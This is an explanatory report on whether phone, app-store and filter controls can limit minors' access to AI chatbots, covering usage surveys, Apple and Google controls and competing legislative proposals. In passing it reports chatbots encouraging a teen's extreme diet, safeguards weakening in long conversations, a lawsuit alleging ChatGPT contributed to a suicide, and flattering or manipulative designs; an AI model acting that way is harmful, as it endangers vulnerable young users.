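# Can controls on phones and computers limit minors' access to general-purpose AI?

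## How device controls work and how minors reach AI models

Device-level controls are limits that the operating system, the app store or filtering software enforces on a phone, tablet or computer. Apple, Google and Microsoft build them into their products, and most parents know them as the settings that block violent games or switch the tablet off at bedtime. Parents, schools and lawmakers now hope to use them to limit what people under 18 can do with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from explaining fractions to keeping a lonely teenager company, and its maker can offer it through many products.

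General-purpose AI is harder to restrict than a violent game, which is one app with one age rating. A child can reach the same AI model through an app, a website, a summary above search results, a contact in a messaging service or a feature of the phone itself. Each of these products is an interface to the model, and blocking one leaves the others available. Whether device controls can limit minors' access therefore depends first on which interfaces minors use, on whose devices, and for what purposes.

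### How many minors use AI, and through what

The most detailed recent numbers are from the United States. In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Some 86% of the children used some form of AI, 52% used it at least weekly and 24% used it every day. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, 81% used AI and 17% used it daily, compared with 92% and 30% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

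Other surveys found lower totals. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reported that 64% of them had used a chatbot and more than a quarter used one daily. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) introduced research that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published in May 2026. In that research, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they use AI, as did 66% of those aged 16 and 17, according to the news site DIGIT.

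Much of the gap between 86% and 64% comes from how the surveys defined AI. Common Sense Media told children that AI includes the summaries at the top of search results, and 75% had used those, more than the 67% who had used a chatbot. Pew asked about chatbots. The American surveys' figures for chatbots alone are closer, though Common Sense Media's are still higher, at 71% for ages 13 to 15 and 77% for ages 16 and 17. Half a year of growth could explain the remaining gap, as could differences in sampling and wording. The British figure may well be an undercount, since DIGIT also reports that many children did not appear to distinguish between AI tools, and a child who mistakes a search summary for an ordinary search result will not report it as AI.

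Common Sense Media found that 89% of children who use AI use it for fun, 85% for schoolwork and 75% to make things such as images, stories or music. Of the same group, 57% have asked AI about their health or body, 49% have asked about decisions on their future, and 37% have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that searching for information was the most common use, reported by 57% of all teenagers, compared with 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun.

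The surveys disagree most about emotional use, and their figures depend on the question asked. Pew's figure for emotional support is 12%, and Ofcom's for using AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" is 11%. Common Sense Media's 37% covers anyone who has ever raised a personal problem with an AI. 13% of young AI users do so weekly or more, and 5% of all the children surveyed would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person. Regular emotional reliance seems to be a minority habit, but the group is so large that this is probably still many young people.

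Asked which AI they use most, 40% of young users named ChatGPT and 24% named a Google tool such as Gemini or search summaries. Common Sense Media points out that Google's summaries appear in a product children already use and that ChatGPT works without an account. About 78% of young users use AI on their own phone, tablet or computer, 44% on a school device and 26% on a shared family device. At ages 9 to 12, fewer use AI on a personal device (64%) and more use it on a school device (47%) or a shared one (37%). A parent who locks down a child's phone therefore blocks the most common route to AI, but many children still have at least one other.

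### Where a limit can sit

Four layers stand between a child and an AI model, and each has different information to act on.

The operating system is the deepest layer on the device itself. Apple, Google and Microsoft let a parent set up a child account, which links the child's sign-in on the device to the parent's account. The operating system then has the child's age and records which apps are open and for how long. It can hide an app, pause the whole device or send the parent a report.

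The app store limits access earlier, at the moment of download, mainly through age ratings. These depend largely on what the developer tells the store about the app's content. Apple (2025) added finer bands for teenagers, at 13+, 16+ and 18+. A rating describes an app as a whole, which suits a game better than a chatbot that can produce both a biology quiz and an explicit story. App store controls also don't cover anything a child opens in a browser.

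Filters control access to websites. A browser filter runs on the device and checks each address against a list or a category such as adult material. A network filter does the same from a home router or a school's equipment, so it covers every device on that network but stops covering a phone that switches to mobile data. Filters work well on addresses but poorly on pages that mix AI with other content, such as a search page, because the AI summary and the ordinary results arrive together.

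The last layer is the AI service, where the company running the model applies its own limits. These provider-side controls, such as ChatGPT's parental controls, are the only ones that routinely act on the content of a conversation. Their weakness is that the service needs some way to learn that the user is a child. One proposed solution is an age signal, a message from the operating system or app store that gives an app the user's age bracket.

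### One request through Apple's Screen Time

On 8 June, Apple (2026) announced a large revision of Screen Time, its parental controls, for release that autumn with iOS 27 and the matching software for iPads and Macs. The following example shows how the revised controls apply to a 12-year-old who wants to use a chatbot.

Apple's parental controls rely on a child account, which Apple requires for children under 13 and offers up to age 18, with some variation by country. The parent adds the account to a Family Sharing group, Apple's term for a set of linked family accounts, and manages the settings from their own device. The child needs a separate account because a child who uses a parent's sign-in gets the parent's access. During setup, the parent can choose which apps the device starts with.

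When the child taps to download the chatbot from the App Store, two checks apply. Ask to Buy, which is on by default under 13, holds the download until a parent approves it. If the app's age rating exceeds the limit the parent has set, the child gets a notice and can ask for an exception. Apple's *Manage your child's access to apps and app requests* describes what happens next. The parent receives the request in the Messages app and can open the app's page and rating details before deciding. If nobody approves the request within 24 hours, it expires and the child has to ask again. An approved app goes on an allowed list. If the parent later blocks it, the icon stays on the screen, dimmed, and the app will not open.

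For a request to reach the parent this way, the parent's account must be among the child's contacts, and the parent must have sent and received messages through Apple's message service within the past 30 days. A parent who messages only on WhatsApp can miss every request, but can still approve in person by signing in on the child's device.

Apple may also ask a parent to approve an app again after a significant change, such as a higher age rating or a new feature. This could matter a lot for AI, because companies keep adding assistants to apps that families approved long ago. Apple's examples don't mention assistants, so it is unclear whether adding one triggers the check.

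If the parent declines, the child may try the chatbot's website instead. Before iOS 27, parents had three settings for the web, as iPhone Life's *Apple Offers Its Best-Yet Child Safety Features* describes: no restriction, a filter for adult sites, or a list of allowed websites that the parent had to enter one by one. Ask to Browse makes the strictest setting more practical. When the child opens a new address in Safari or another supported browser, the device blocks the page and sends the parent a request. The parent can then build the list from the child's requests instead of guessing it in advance. Under this setting, a chatbot's website is blocked by default, like any other site the parent hasn't approved.

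Parents who allow a chatbot can limit how long and when their child uses it. Apple's Time Allowances set daily time limits for categories of app. Apple names entertainment, games and social media as categories, but not AI. According to 9to5Mac (2026), parents can also create their own categories, move apps between them and assign a category when approving a download, so they can set up an allowance for AI themselves. When the time runs out, the child can tap for one more minute or ask for longer. Schedules restrict apps by time of day, for example by making the chatbot unavailable during school hours and available after dinner.

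Minors can reach AI without downloading anything, because Apple builds it into the phone's own apps, including Photos, Safari, Messages and Mail (Apple, 2026). Screen Time has separate switches for these AI features, which Apple's *Family Sharing and parental controls overview for kids and teens* explains to children. Children can use the newest Siri only if they are 13 or over and have a parent's permission, though younger children can use an earlier version. The same minimum age applies to extensions that connect Apple's features to outside models such as ChatGPT. Parents can also choose whether Siri uses the web to answer general questions. Apple's *Change Intelligence & Siri settings in Screen Time on Mac* describes similar switches for Macs, and Common Sense Media's guide for parents adds that parents can set Siri to ask before it sends anything to ChatGPT.

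So Apple's finest controls govern Apple's own AI features. Another company's chatbot is, to Screen Time, one more app or one more web address.

### The same request at fifteen

Ask to Buy and Ask to Browse are on by default only for children under 13. The filter for adult websites stays on up to 18, according to Apple's *Use Screen Time to manage your child's iPhone or iPad*, but there is no obvious reason for that filter to block a general-purpose chatbot, which is not an adult website in the ordinary sense. Unless local law requires more or a parent has changed the settings, a 15-year-old can install any chatbot rated within the age limit and open most of the others in a browser.

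These defaults make sense for a general tool, since few parents want to approve every site a 15-year-old visits. They also mean that Apple's automatic protection is weakest at the ages when minors use AI most.

How much of iOS 27 is new is debatable. *Child Safety Features in appleOS 27* (2026), a running collection of commentary, includes the technology reviewer Jennifer Pattison Tuohy's view that Apple announced little beyond a redesigned interface. That undersells Ask to Browse, which changes how much work an allowed list takes. Tuohy made a stronger complaint after the release, that using the new Screen Time on any one device meant updating every Apple device in the family group to the latest software. Apple says that devices too old for the update do not prevent this, but Tuohy reported that some users could turn on the new features only after deleting old devices from their accounts.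 The writer Dan Moren's child uses a 2017 iPad that cannot run the new software at all, and many young children use hand-me-downs. Apple lets such families keep the previous version of Screen Time, without the new features.

### Google's Family Link

Family Link provides equivalent controls on Android phones and Chromebooks. A parent creates or supervises the child's Google account and manages it from an app. The Google Play store compares whatever the child picks with the content rating the parent has chosen and, if the parent has asked for approvals, holds the download until the parent approves it. In the Chrome browser, the parent can allow all sites, have Google try to block explicit ones, or limit the child to an approved list. The parent can also set time limits for the whole device or for single apps.

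Device controls are weakest on the web. PhoneArena says Family Link can lock Chrome to approved sites, but it calls filtering outside Google's own services "the weaker part of the package" and prefers Apple's approach of building approval into the system. For AI, both companies' controls leave parents with similar choices. A filter aimed at explicit material will usually let a general-purpose chatbot through. To stop it, a parent has to either block the chatbot by name, which requires knowing its name, or limit the child to a list of approved sites, which also blocks much of the harmless web.

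### Blocking, timing, filtering and reporting

"Parental controls on AI" can mean at least four things. Blocking denies the child all access to an interface. A time limit caps how many minutes the child can use it. Filtering lets the child use it but removes some of the content. Reporting tells the parent what happened but doesn't directly change anything for the child.

Devices are well equipped to block apps and sites and to limit time on them, since both require only knowing which app or site is in use. Filtering content is harder. Apple's Communication Safety feature detects nudity, gore and violence in photos and videos on the device and intervenes before the child views or sends them, but Screen Time does not filter text conversations with another company's chatbot this way. Activity reports show parents which apps and sites the child uses most and for how long, and Apple assures children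 that parents cannot read their messages. For ChatGPT, a parent would see the time spent but not the conversation.

Children use the same AI app for different purposes. Among young users, 85% want help with schoolwork and 37% have brought the app a personal problem. Most parents would treat these uses differently, but a device can only block both, allow both, or limit the total time spent on them.

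Researchers on family life group all four measures under two broader terms. In restrictive mediation, parents manage media use with rules, blocks and limits, while in active mediation they talk with their children about media, use it with them and give advice. An example of restrictive mediation is the quick advice for Apple devices from Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, which is to activate parental controls, enable Screen Time and restrict content. Device settings don't show active mediation, so surveys are needed to measure how common it is. In March 2026, 56% of the children Common Sense Media surveyed said a parent had talked to them about using AI safely. The share was 59% among those who use AI and 36% among those who do not, which suggests that parents often have this talk after their children start using AI.

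The two can overlap. When a child asks for access to a chatbot through Ask to Browse, the same software lets a parent talk with the child about why they want it or, if busy, decline without discussion.

### What it would take to "meaningfully limit" access

No control stops every child, but imperfect controls, such as locks on liquor cabinets, can still be worth using. "Meaningfully limit" needs a standard that a control could either meet or miss, so this report uses four tests.

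**Coverage** is the share of a child's total AI use that a control reaches, counting every device, including those the parent does not manage. The control has to reach the routes minors actually use. Blocking the ChatGPT app does not block AI search summaries, which more children have used than any chatbot, or limit AI use on a school laptop.

**Resistance.** The control has to withstand a motivated teenager, who may try bypass (defeating the control on the device it is meant to govern) or displacement (moving to a device, account or service it does not govern). Such motivation is common. 42% of daily users told Common Sense Media that a month without AI would be hard for them. Among those who use it for homework every day, 28% have trouble starting or finishing the work without it.

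**Uptake.** Families have to switch the control on and keep it on. Defaults make this more likely, while old iPads and missed messages make it less likely. If few homes use a control, it may be a poor basis for public policy even if it works perfectly in those homes.

Shortfalls on these three tests compound. In a hypothetical example, a control covers 80% of the ways a group of teenagers reaches AI, withstands 80% of attempts to get around it, and runs in half of their homes. If the three shares are independent, the control governs about a third of the group's use (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32). The share would probably be lower for the heaviest users, because the teenagers most determined to keep using AI are also the most likely to find a route the control doesn't cover.

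The control must have a **net benefit**, meaning that it does more good than harm. A control could pass every other test and fail this one. There is harm to prevent, since about 17% of young chatbot users say a chatbot has shown or told them something that was not all right or not meant for their age, and only a third of those told a trusted adult. Among daily users, 54% also feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media notes that a single survey cannot establish whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. If it is mostly that lonely children turn to AI, taking the chatbot away would not address the cause of their loneliness and might remove a source of comfort.

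A block also causes overblocking, the loss of harmless or useful material. Three-quarters of the 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI have asked it about their health or body, including some questions they would rather not ask a parent. Among children who struggle to focus on school assignments, 56% use AI for schoolwork weekly, compared with 45% of their classmates, so a ban would affect them more. Whether it hurts or helps them depends on whether they use AI to learn or to do the work for them. Screen Time can't distinguish between these uses because it records both as minutes in an app.

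The balance also changes with age. A nine-year-old may lose very little by not having a chatbot, and it is reasonable to limit the child's tablet to an approved list of apps and websites. The same list would block much of what a 17-year-old student needs, when that student is about a year from legal adulthood.

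## The main views on where the control should sit

Lawmakers, companies and campaigners mostly agree that children need some protection when they use AI, but they disagree about who should provide it. American state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Much of the argument began earlier, over social media. For example, the sponsor's statement of intent for a 2025 Texas law on app stores, reprinted in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), mentions social media but not AI.

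Four positions cover most of the debate. Some people want the phone to control access. Others want AI companies to have a legal duty to protect children. Civil-liberties groups object to compulsory age checks and bans wherever they are applied. Many people who study or advise families think restriction should not be the main tool for teenagers.

### The phone as a single checkpoint

Most online services rely on users to state their own age. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, complained in April 2026 that children "can bypass age requirements by simply typing in a different birthday". His bill, described in the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan “Parents Decide Act” to Protect Kids Online* (2026), would require Apple, Google and other makers of operating systems to verify the user's age once, when a family first turns on a new phone or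 tablet. The parent could then set limits on apps, social media and AI platforms, and the operating system would pass the age and the limits on to each app.

Controls on the device appeal to parents because there is only one set to learn. Cristi Waltz, who wrote to Congress in support of a similar bill, complained of "a complicated web of contradictory, unreliable parental controls that change between apps". Her letter is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), a collection that members submitted for a hearing on children's online safety. Her point applies strongly to AI, because a teenager may use three chatbots in a week, each with its own settings or none, and new ones appear faster than a parent can learn about them. A check on the phone could cover a chatbot that nobody in the family had heard of.

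Texas lawmakers put the control in the app store. Their App Store Accountability Act requires stores to verify users' age groups and ask a parent before a minor downloads almost any app. In *It's Time to Hold Big Tech Accountable and Equip Parents*, Angela Paxton, the state senator behind the law, compared app stores with shops that must check a customer's age before selling alcohol or tobacco. She also argued that parents are making decisions on bad information, because developers often rate their own apps and even an attentive parent can approve an unsuitable one. Under the law, a store must ask the parent again when a developer reports a significant change to an app, including a material change to how it works. That would plausibly cover adding an AI assistant to a messaging app.

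Another argument is that rules would be easier to enforce at the app store. Apple and Google run the stores that supply most phone apps, so a regulator would have to watch two large companies instead of thousands of developers, many of them small or abroad. A law aimed at the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini could easily miss a lesser-known chatbot that a child switches to.

Social media companies backed this approach early. When Utah's legislature passed an app store law in March 2025, Meta, X and Snap issued a joint statement calling the app store "the best place" to verify a child's age (Fortune, 2025). Meta's *Why Social Media Bans Alone Can’t Solve the Age Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that this approach would better protect privacy. If every app has to verify age itself, families must upload sensitive documents to dozens of companies, some of which lack the security to protect them.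 With the phone as "a single, secure checkpoint", they would prove their age once. Meta also cites reports that teenagers got around Australia's social media ban for under-16s by getting past inconsistent age checks or moving to apps the ban didn't cover. It expects any limit on young people to run into the same trouble until there is a settled way to establish age.

Meta has an obvious interest in putting the check in the app store, since it runs Instagram and Meta AI, and such a check would leave much of the verification to Apple and Google. Its claim of public support is still credible. A 2025 Fabrizio Ward poll found that 82% of American voters wanted app stores to get parental approval before minors download apps, though the firm ran it for the Digital Childhood Alliance, which campaigns for such laws. The letters to Congress are weaker evidence because many repeat whole paragraphs word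 for word. Neither the poll nor the letters can show whether requiring parents to approve downloads would limit a child's use of AI.

Supporters of a device checkpoint disagree about how much parents should have to do. Texas requires parents to consent to each download and forbids blanket consent. Gottheimer promises that parents "won't be pestered with regular requests" unless they opt in.

They also disagree about proof of age. Gottheimer wants operating systems to verify it. Buffy Wicks, the assembly member behind California's Digital Age Assurance Act, supports a lighter approach, as do the four senators who introduced a federal bill of the same name in July 2026. Under the federal bill, the operating system would collect an age when someone creates an account and give apps only an age bracket. Senator Cynthia Lummis praised the bill for "keeping government IDs and facial scans out of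 the equation", according to the Office of Sen. Andy Kim's *Senators Kim, Schiff, Lummis, Barrasso Introduce Bill to Protect Children Online* (2026). This approach intrudes less on everyone, but its accuracy depends more on people entering the right age.

### What Apple and Google say about sharing the duty

Apple and Google would have to run these checks, and both object to running them for everyone. In its white paper *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025), Apple compared its App Store to a mall, where the merchant who sells alcohol checks the buyer's ID but the mall doesn't ask people going to the food court for their date of birth. Apple argued that only a fraction of apps need to verify age, so a check at the app store would needlessly collect passports and driving licences from millions of people. Many American children have no government ID, and their parents would have to provide even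 more sensitive documents.

The analogy suits a gambling app better than a general-purpose chatbot, which is more like a restaurant with a bar inside. If risky services should check ages themselves, ChatGPT and Gemini would be among them, and together they would have to establish the ages of an enormous number of people. Apple's principle of collecting as little data as possible therefore doesn't settle where to check ages for AI.

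Apple's alternative lets a parent share a child's age range, but not the birth date, with a particular app. Hilary Ware, the company's head of privacy, set out its conditions for any law in a December 2025 letter, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee published in the same collection. Ware wrote that parents should state the child's age and decide whether apps receive the age range, and that any checks should focus on whether the person claiming to be the parent is an adult. Ware also described the duty as shared, so that developers who already know a user's age, for example, could not disregard it. For an AI company, that could mean acting on what a child says in conversation even if the phone reports that the user is an adult.

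A week later Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Congress to lobby against the federal App Store Accountability Act. Bloomberg Government's *Apple’s Cook Presses Congress Over Child Online Safety Bill* (2025) described the version Apple preferred as one that "puts the burden of protecting kids on parents". Apple would presumably dispute that description, since it had also endorsed the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and praised it for holding platforms accountable for the design of their services.

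Google proposes a clearer division of responsibility between app stores and developers. In *Google’s legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online*, Ghanem (2025), a director of public policy at Google, argued that app stores should send age signals only to developers whose apps may pose risks to minors, and only with permission from the user or a parent. Those developers would then be responsible for protections such as filtering content or prompting breaks, because they know their own apps best. Ghanem objected that Utah's bill would tell millions of developers which users are children, including the makers of weather apps, who don't need to know. He also accused Meta and other companies of trying to "offload their own responsibilities", and pointed out that children can reach these services in many ways besides apps.

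By that logic, Google would itself be responsible for protecting minors who use Gemini. Google has also been active in shaping the rules. McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products. New America's *App Stores vs. Platforms* (2025) described companies treating age verification laws as inevitable and lobbying to shift the cost to one another. The companies' interests are a reason to check their factual claims carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong. For example, it is still true that a weather app doesn't need to know a child's age.

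### A legal duty for the AI company

Child-safety groups tend to focus on what chatbots say to minors. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave the example of a teenager who asks a chatbot for a 900-calorie diet and gets encouragement. Device controls don't filter such conversations, so these groups look to the company that runs the chatbot for safeguards.

Torney's example comes from Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls*, which also recounts the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his mental health. His parents allege in a lawsuit that the chatbot repeatedly directed him to crisis resources but at other times responded dangerously, and that it contributed to his death. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long conversations. Gottheimer cites a very similar case to support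 verifying age on the device, arguing that a chatbot can't protect a child if it can't detect that the user is one. Supporters of a company duty reply that knowing the user's age achieves little unless the company has built a safer way for the chatbot to respond.

They usually want the law to impose a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Erich Mische, who heads the suicide-prevention organisation SAVE, asked Congress in December 2025 to make this duty enforceable against technology companies. He wrote that parents are fighting "a technological battle they cannot win alone". He argued that makers of cars, toys, medicine and food already work under such a duty, and that companies whose products shape children's mental health should not be held to a lower standard. He also wanted technology and AI companies to pay for warning labels, school training and independent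 research, but to have no say in the content.

Congress has been reluctant to impose a duty of care. In June 2026 the House passed a package of online safety bills by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators considered essential, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The campaign for one has continued. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation on 30 November, calls for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies instead of voluntary commitments.

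Other proposals regulate particular product features. In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, Weiner (2026) blamed emotionally engaging designs that risk manipulating young people who come to chatbots for support and advice. In September, California's governor signed a set of child-safety bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Torney suggested that companies could block younger users from emotional-support conversations altogether, which would limit chatbot use by purpose in a way that device controls do not.

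The other argument for putting safeguards inside the AI service is fairness to parents. Emily Cherkin, a Seattle parent of two teenagers who campaigns for more intentional use of technology in schools, told Consumer Reports that "any illusion of control still puts the burden on parents". Parents have to find, understand and switch on the settings for each product. Cherkin also noted that schools hand out devices with built-in AI tools, which parents generally can't configure. Safeguards inside the service could also apply on those devices, at least where the service knows who is using it.

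A duty of care could lead to universal age checks, which its supporters may never have asked for. A company that owes special protection to minors has to work out which users are minors, and if mistakes are expensive, it may decide to check everyone. In its own letter to the House subcommittee, Engine, an advocacy group for startups, welcomed bills that avoid liability standards so strict that they would require age verification in practice.

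OpenAI has published a plan for teenage users that includes age estimation, age-appropriate safeguards and parental controls. In a letter to the same hearing, it endorsed three bills that assign the main work to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. The commission would run a public awareness campaign, study existing safety tools and write educational material about chatbots. As OpenAI described them, none of the bills would place a duty of care on the company.

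### The cost of compulsory checks and bans

To identify minors, a service or app store has to ask adults their age too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, bases its opposition on this. Tsukayama (2026), in *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*, criticised the California law that Wicks sponsored, arguing that such requirements put unconstitutional barriers between people of all ages and the information they want to reach. Applied to AI, the requirements would restrict access to a tool that many people now use to look things up. A 16-year-old might need a parent's permission to ask about contraception or about abuse by that parent.

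The EFF's second complaint concerns small and open-source developers. Apple can add an age system to the iPhone, but volunteers maintain some computer operating systems without an account system or a legal department. The EFF also argues that no available method of age verification does well at protecting privacy, handling data safely and giving everyone access. An identity document reveals a lot of personal information and excludes people who lack one, while a typed birth date reveals very little but is easy to fake.

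An American court accepted much of the argument about speech. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas app store law before it took effect and compared it to making every bookstore check every customer's age at the door, according to Trusted Future's *App Store Based Age Verification Policy Proposal*, a campaign document against such laws. He said the state was enforcing parental control "when the parents already have control". Texas appealed. The *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 order in which the appeals judges described the law's purpose more sympathetically, as helping parents supervise children's downloads and purchases.

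The R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government, had asked the Texas governor to veto the bill. Withrow, in *R Street Letter to Governor Abbott in Opposition to SB 2420*, called it a mandate to "replicate protections that are already easily available" to parents. That fairly describes what a determined parent can do with Ask to Buy or Family Link, but it doesn't establish how many families use them.

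In ITIF's August 2026 report, Ambrose warns of "moral panic" but accepts that recent child suicides and violence establish a need for effective rules on chatbots. The report opposes age checks for all users, bans on chatbots for all minors, content restrictions and legal limits on how long people may use chatbots. It also warns against making a scapegoat of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Ambrose argues that legislators are copying policies that already failed for social media, and that these policies would cut children off from useful tools without dealing with the documented harms.

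ITIF wants Congress to require operating systems to offer a device control called a "trustworthy child flag", which a parent could switch on when setting up a device or later. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is underage, and those that serve age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content. Adults would not have to do or prove anything. ITIF also wants AI companies to offer time limits, privacy settings and content filters that parents can easily find, and it wants policymakers to address how chatbots handle conversations about suicide. Because the flag would be voluntary, it would protect only children whose parents switch it on.

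The CHATBOT Act, which senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and push notifications in their children's chatbots. ITIF and the EFF disagree over whether giving all parents the same powers respects the differences between families or overrides them. Ambrose, for ITIF, calls the bill flawed but right to give parents the leading role. Mullin (2026) states the EFF's objection in the title of *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, but agrees that it makes sense for Congress to hold hearings on AI.

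### Guidance and growing autonomy

Parental approval and age checks both focus on controlling access. Researchers who study family life and how children use technology often start instead from what a young person needs to learn. A 17-year-old will soon be an adult with unrestricted AI at work or university. If the chatbot was mostly locked at home, they may arrive with little practice in judging when its answers are wrong or flattering, or when they need a person's help. Guided use gives them that practice while an adult is still nearby.

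Parents also depend on what a young person chooses to tell them. Often only the teenager can tell a parent whether they asked ChatGPT about chemistry or about a friend's self-harm. If they are likely to lose the app when they ask for help, they have a reason to keep quiet. On this argument, a strict control could leave a parent knowing less about the conversations that matter most.

Advice can also help on devices that a parent's settings don't cover. A teenager who knows not to treat a chatbot's medical answer as a diagnosis still knows it when using a school laptop or a friend's phone. Stephen Balkam, who founded the Family Online Safety Institute, recommends that parents keep talking with their children about when and how to use AI safely, including for questions about mental health and schoolwork. His organisation offers a written family agreement to make expectations explicit. He also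 wants more protective policies and more responsibility from companies.

Digital literacy, the skill of judging and using online information, has wider support than any restriction. ITIF recommends teaching it. The EFF opposed California's new restrictions on social media for under-16s but supported two bills that require schools to teach digital literacy. The governor signed the restrictions and the two bills on the same day (Liu and Alajaji, 2026, *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*). People disagree about who should write the lessons. OpenAI has offered its own literacy plan, while Mische wants AI companies to fund such education but have no influence over it.

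Guidance takes time and some knowledge of AI, so Cherkin's complaint about the burden on parents applies to talking with children as much as to managing settings. Guidance may also do little for a teenager in a crisis late at night, and few people would rely on it for a seven-year-old. The case for making it the main tool is much stronger for 16-year-olds than for 9-year-olds.

### Where the positions fit together

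Several of these positions depend on each other. Gottheimer said his bill "will only work if the apps, social media companies, and AI platforms cooperate", because a phone that reports a child's age achieves nothing if the chatbot ignores it. He has also cosponsored the Kids Online Safety Act. When Meta announced an agreement with state attorneys general, it said it was improving its detection of teenagers who give adult birthdays, but it still asked app stores for verified ages. In principle, combining the approaches is simple, with the device supplying an age and the AI company applying the protections. Google's proposal divides the work this way.

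Device controls can also satisfy many privacy concerns if they are voluntary and share little information. ITIF's child flag and Apple's age-range tool both leave the decision to the parent. Device controls are harder to reconcile with these concerns when a law requires everyone to take part, including adults with no children and teenagers whose parents would rather not use the controls.

Parents can both approve downloads and guide their children. The College Republicans at Indiana University told Congress that requiring approval for downloads would help start discussions between parents and children about online safety. Such discussions seem most likely with younger children, since a teenager who expects a refusal may stop asking.

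Other conflicts will remain even with better design. A ban on chatbots for all minors is incompatible with teaching them to use chatbots well, and universal proof of age is incompatible with anonymous access. Another dispute concerns liability when the device is wrong. Suppose a phone reports that its user is an adult, but the user mentions starting seventh grade. Engine argues that startups should only have to follow the signal they receive, without investigating further, because the risk is too great for them. Apple argues that developers must not disregard what they already know. AI companies receive far more such clues than a weather app does, so lawmakers' choice of rule could matter more for chatbots than for most other software.

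### The factual questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is about values, and evidence can't decide it. People may agree on every fact and still differ over how much privacy adults should give up to protect children, or how much freedom a 15-year-old should have from a parent. But each position also relies on factual claims that may be wrong:

1. How often do minors get past the controls on their own devices? The case for a single checkpoint weakens quickly if the teenagers at greatest risk can avoid it.

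2. Can a device recognise AI wherever it appears? The promise that every app will inherit one setting is worth less if much of children's AI use happens outside separate AI apps.

3. Can the device pass a reliable age to the AI service, including through a browser, without collecting identity documents from everyone? Gottheimer and Wicks both need the signal to arrive. The EFF expects the cost in privacy and access to be too high even if it does.

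4. How well can AI companies identify minors and respond to dangerous conversations? A duty of care gives them a reason to try, but cannot by itself make the technology accurate. If they often mistake adults for children or miss a crisis, their view of the conversation is worth less than its supporters hope.

5. Do parents use voluntary controls? ITIF and R Street rely on families to take up tools that nobody forces on them. Low use would strengthen the argument for safer defaults or a duty on companies, though it would not answer the objection to checking everyone's age.

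6. Do restriction and monitoring make teenagers less willing to tell their parents things? If they do, a control could reduce the risk from AI while making other dangers harder to notice. The answer may depend on the child's age and on how the parent introduces the rule.

7. Do limits reduce AI use or harm, or do they mostly move the use elsewhere? A fall in minutes on one phone would look like success to the parent reading the report. It would mean little if the same conversations continued on another device.

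## Whether minors get past controls on their own devices

In a survey of more than 4,000 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, 91% of the parents used parental controls or monitoring tools. Of the children, 41% had tried to get round them, and 49% of those who tried found it easy, which is about one in five of all the children surveyed (0.41 × 0.49 = 0.20). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, published the survey in August 2026, and Turner reported the results in *Children Easily Bypassing Parental Controls, ICO Finds*.

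This is the most direct evidence available, but it doesn't give a success rate. A child who guessed at a passcode once and gave up counts the same as one who gets past a bedtime limit every night. MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026) describes the 41% as having tried to bypass "parental monitoring tools", so the figure may include teenagers who turned off location sharing but never tried to get around an app limit. The figure also doesn't separate attempts to reach AI from attempts to reach games or social media.

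FamilyBond (2026), a company developing child-safety software, reported a much higher number. It used AI to analyse thousands of posts in public parenting forums and reported that 67.5% of children who attempt a bypass succeed (95% confidence interval 63.9% to 71.1%). By the usual formula, that interval implies about 650 attempts. The interval accounts for chance variation among those attempts, but not for bias in which parents choose to post.

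Forum posts probably overstate how often children get past controls, because parents have little reason to write about controls that worked. If 100 children attempted a bypass and 30 succeeded, and parents wrote about half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, the forum would contain 15 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 68% instead of 30%. Parents also can't post about bypasses they never noticed, which makes bypasses look rarer, but this effect is probably smaller. FamilyBond also has a commercial interest, since it offers its own product as an alternative to traditional controls. The most common method in its data, at 35.5% of bypass discussions, was to use a school laptop or tablet, which leaves the controls on the child's own device intact.

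Minors can get past controls on their own devices by exploiting a weakness in the parent's passcode or password, the software, the identity attached to the account, or the network. Different people can fix these weaknesses. A parent can change a passcode, for example, but only Apple, Google or Microsoft can fix a bug in its own controls.

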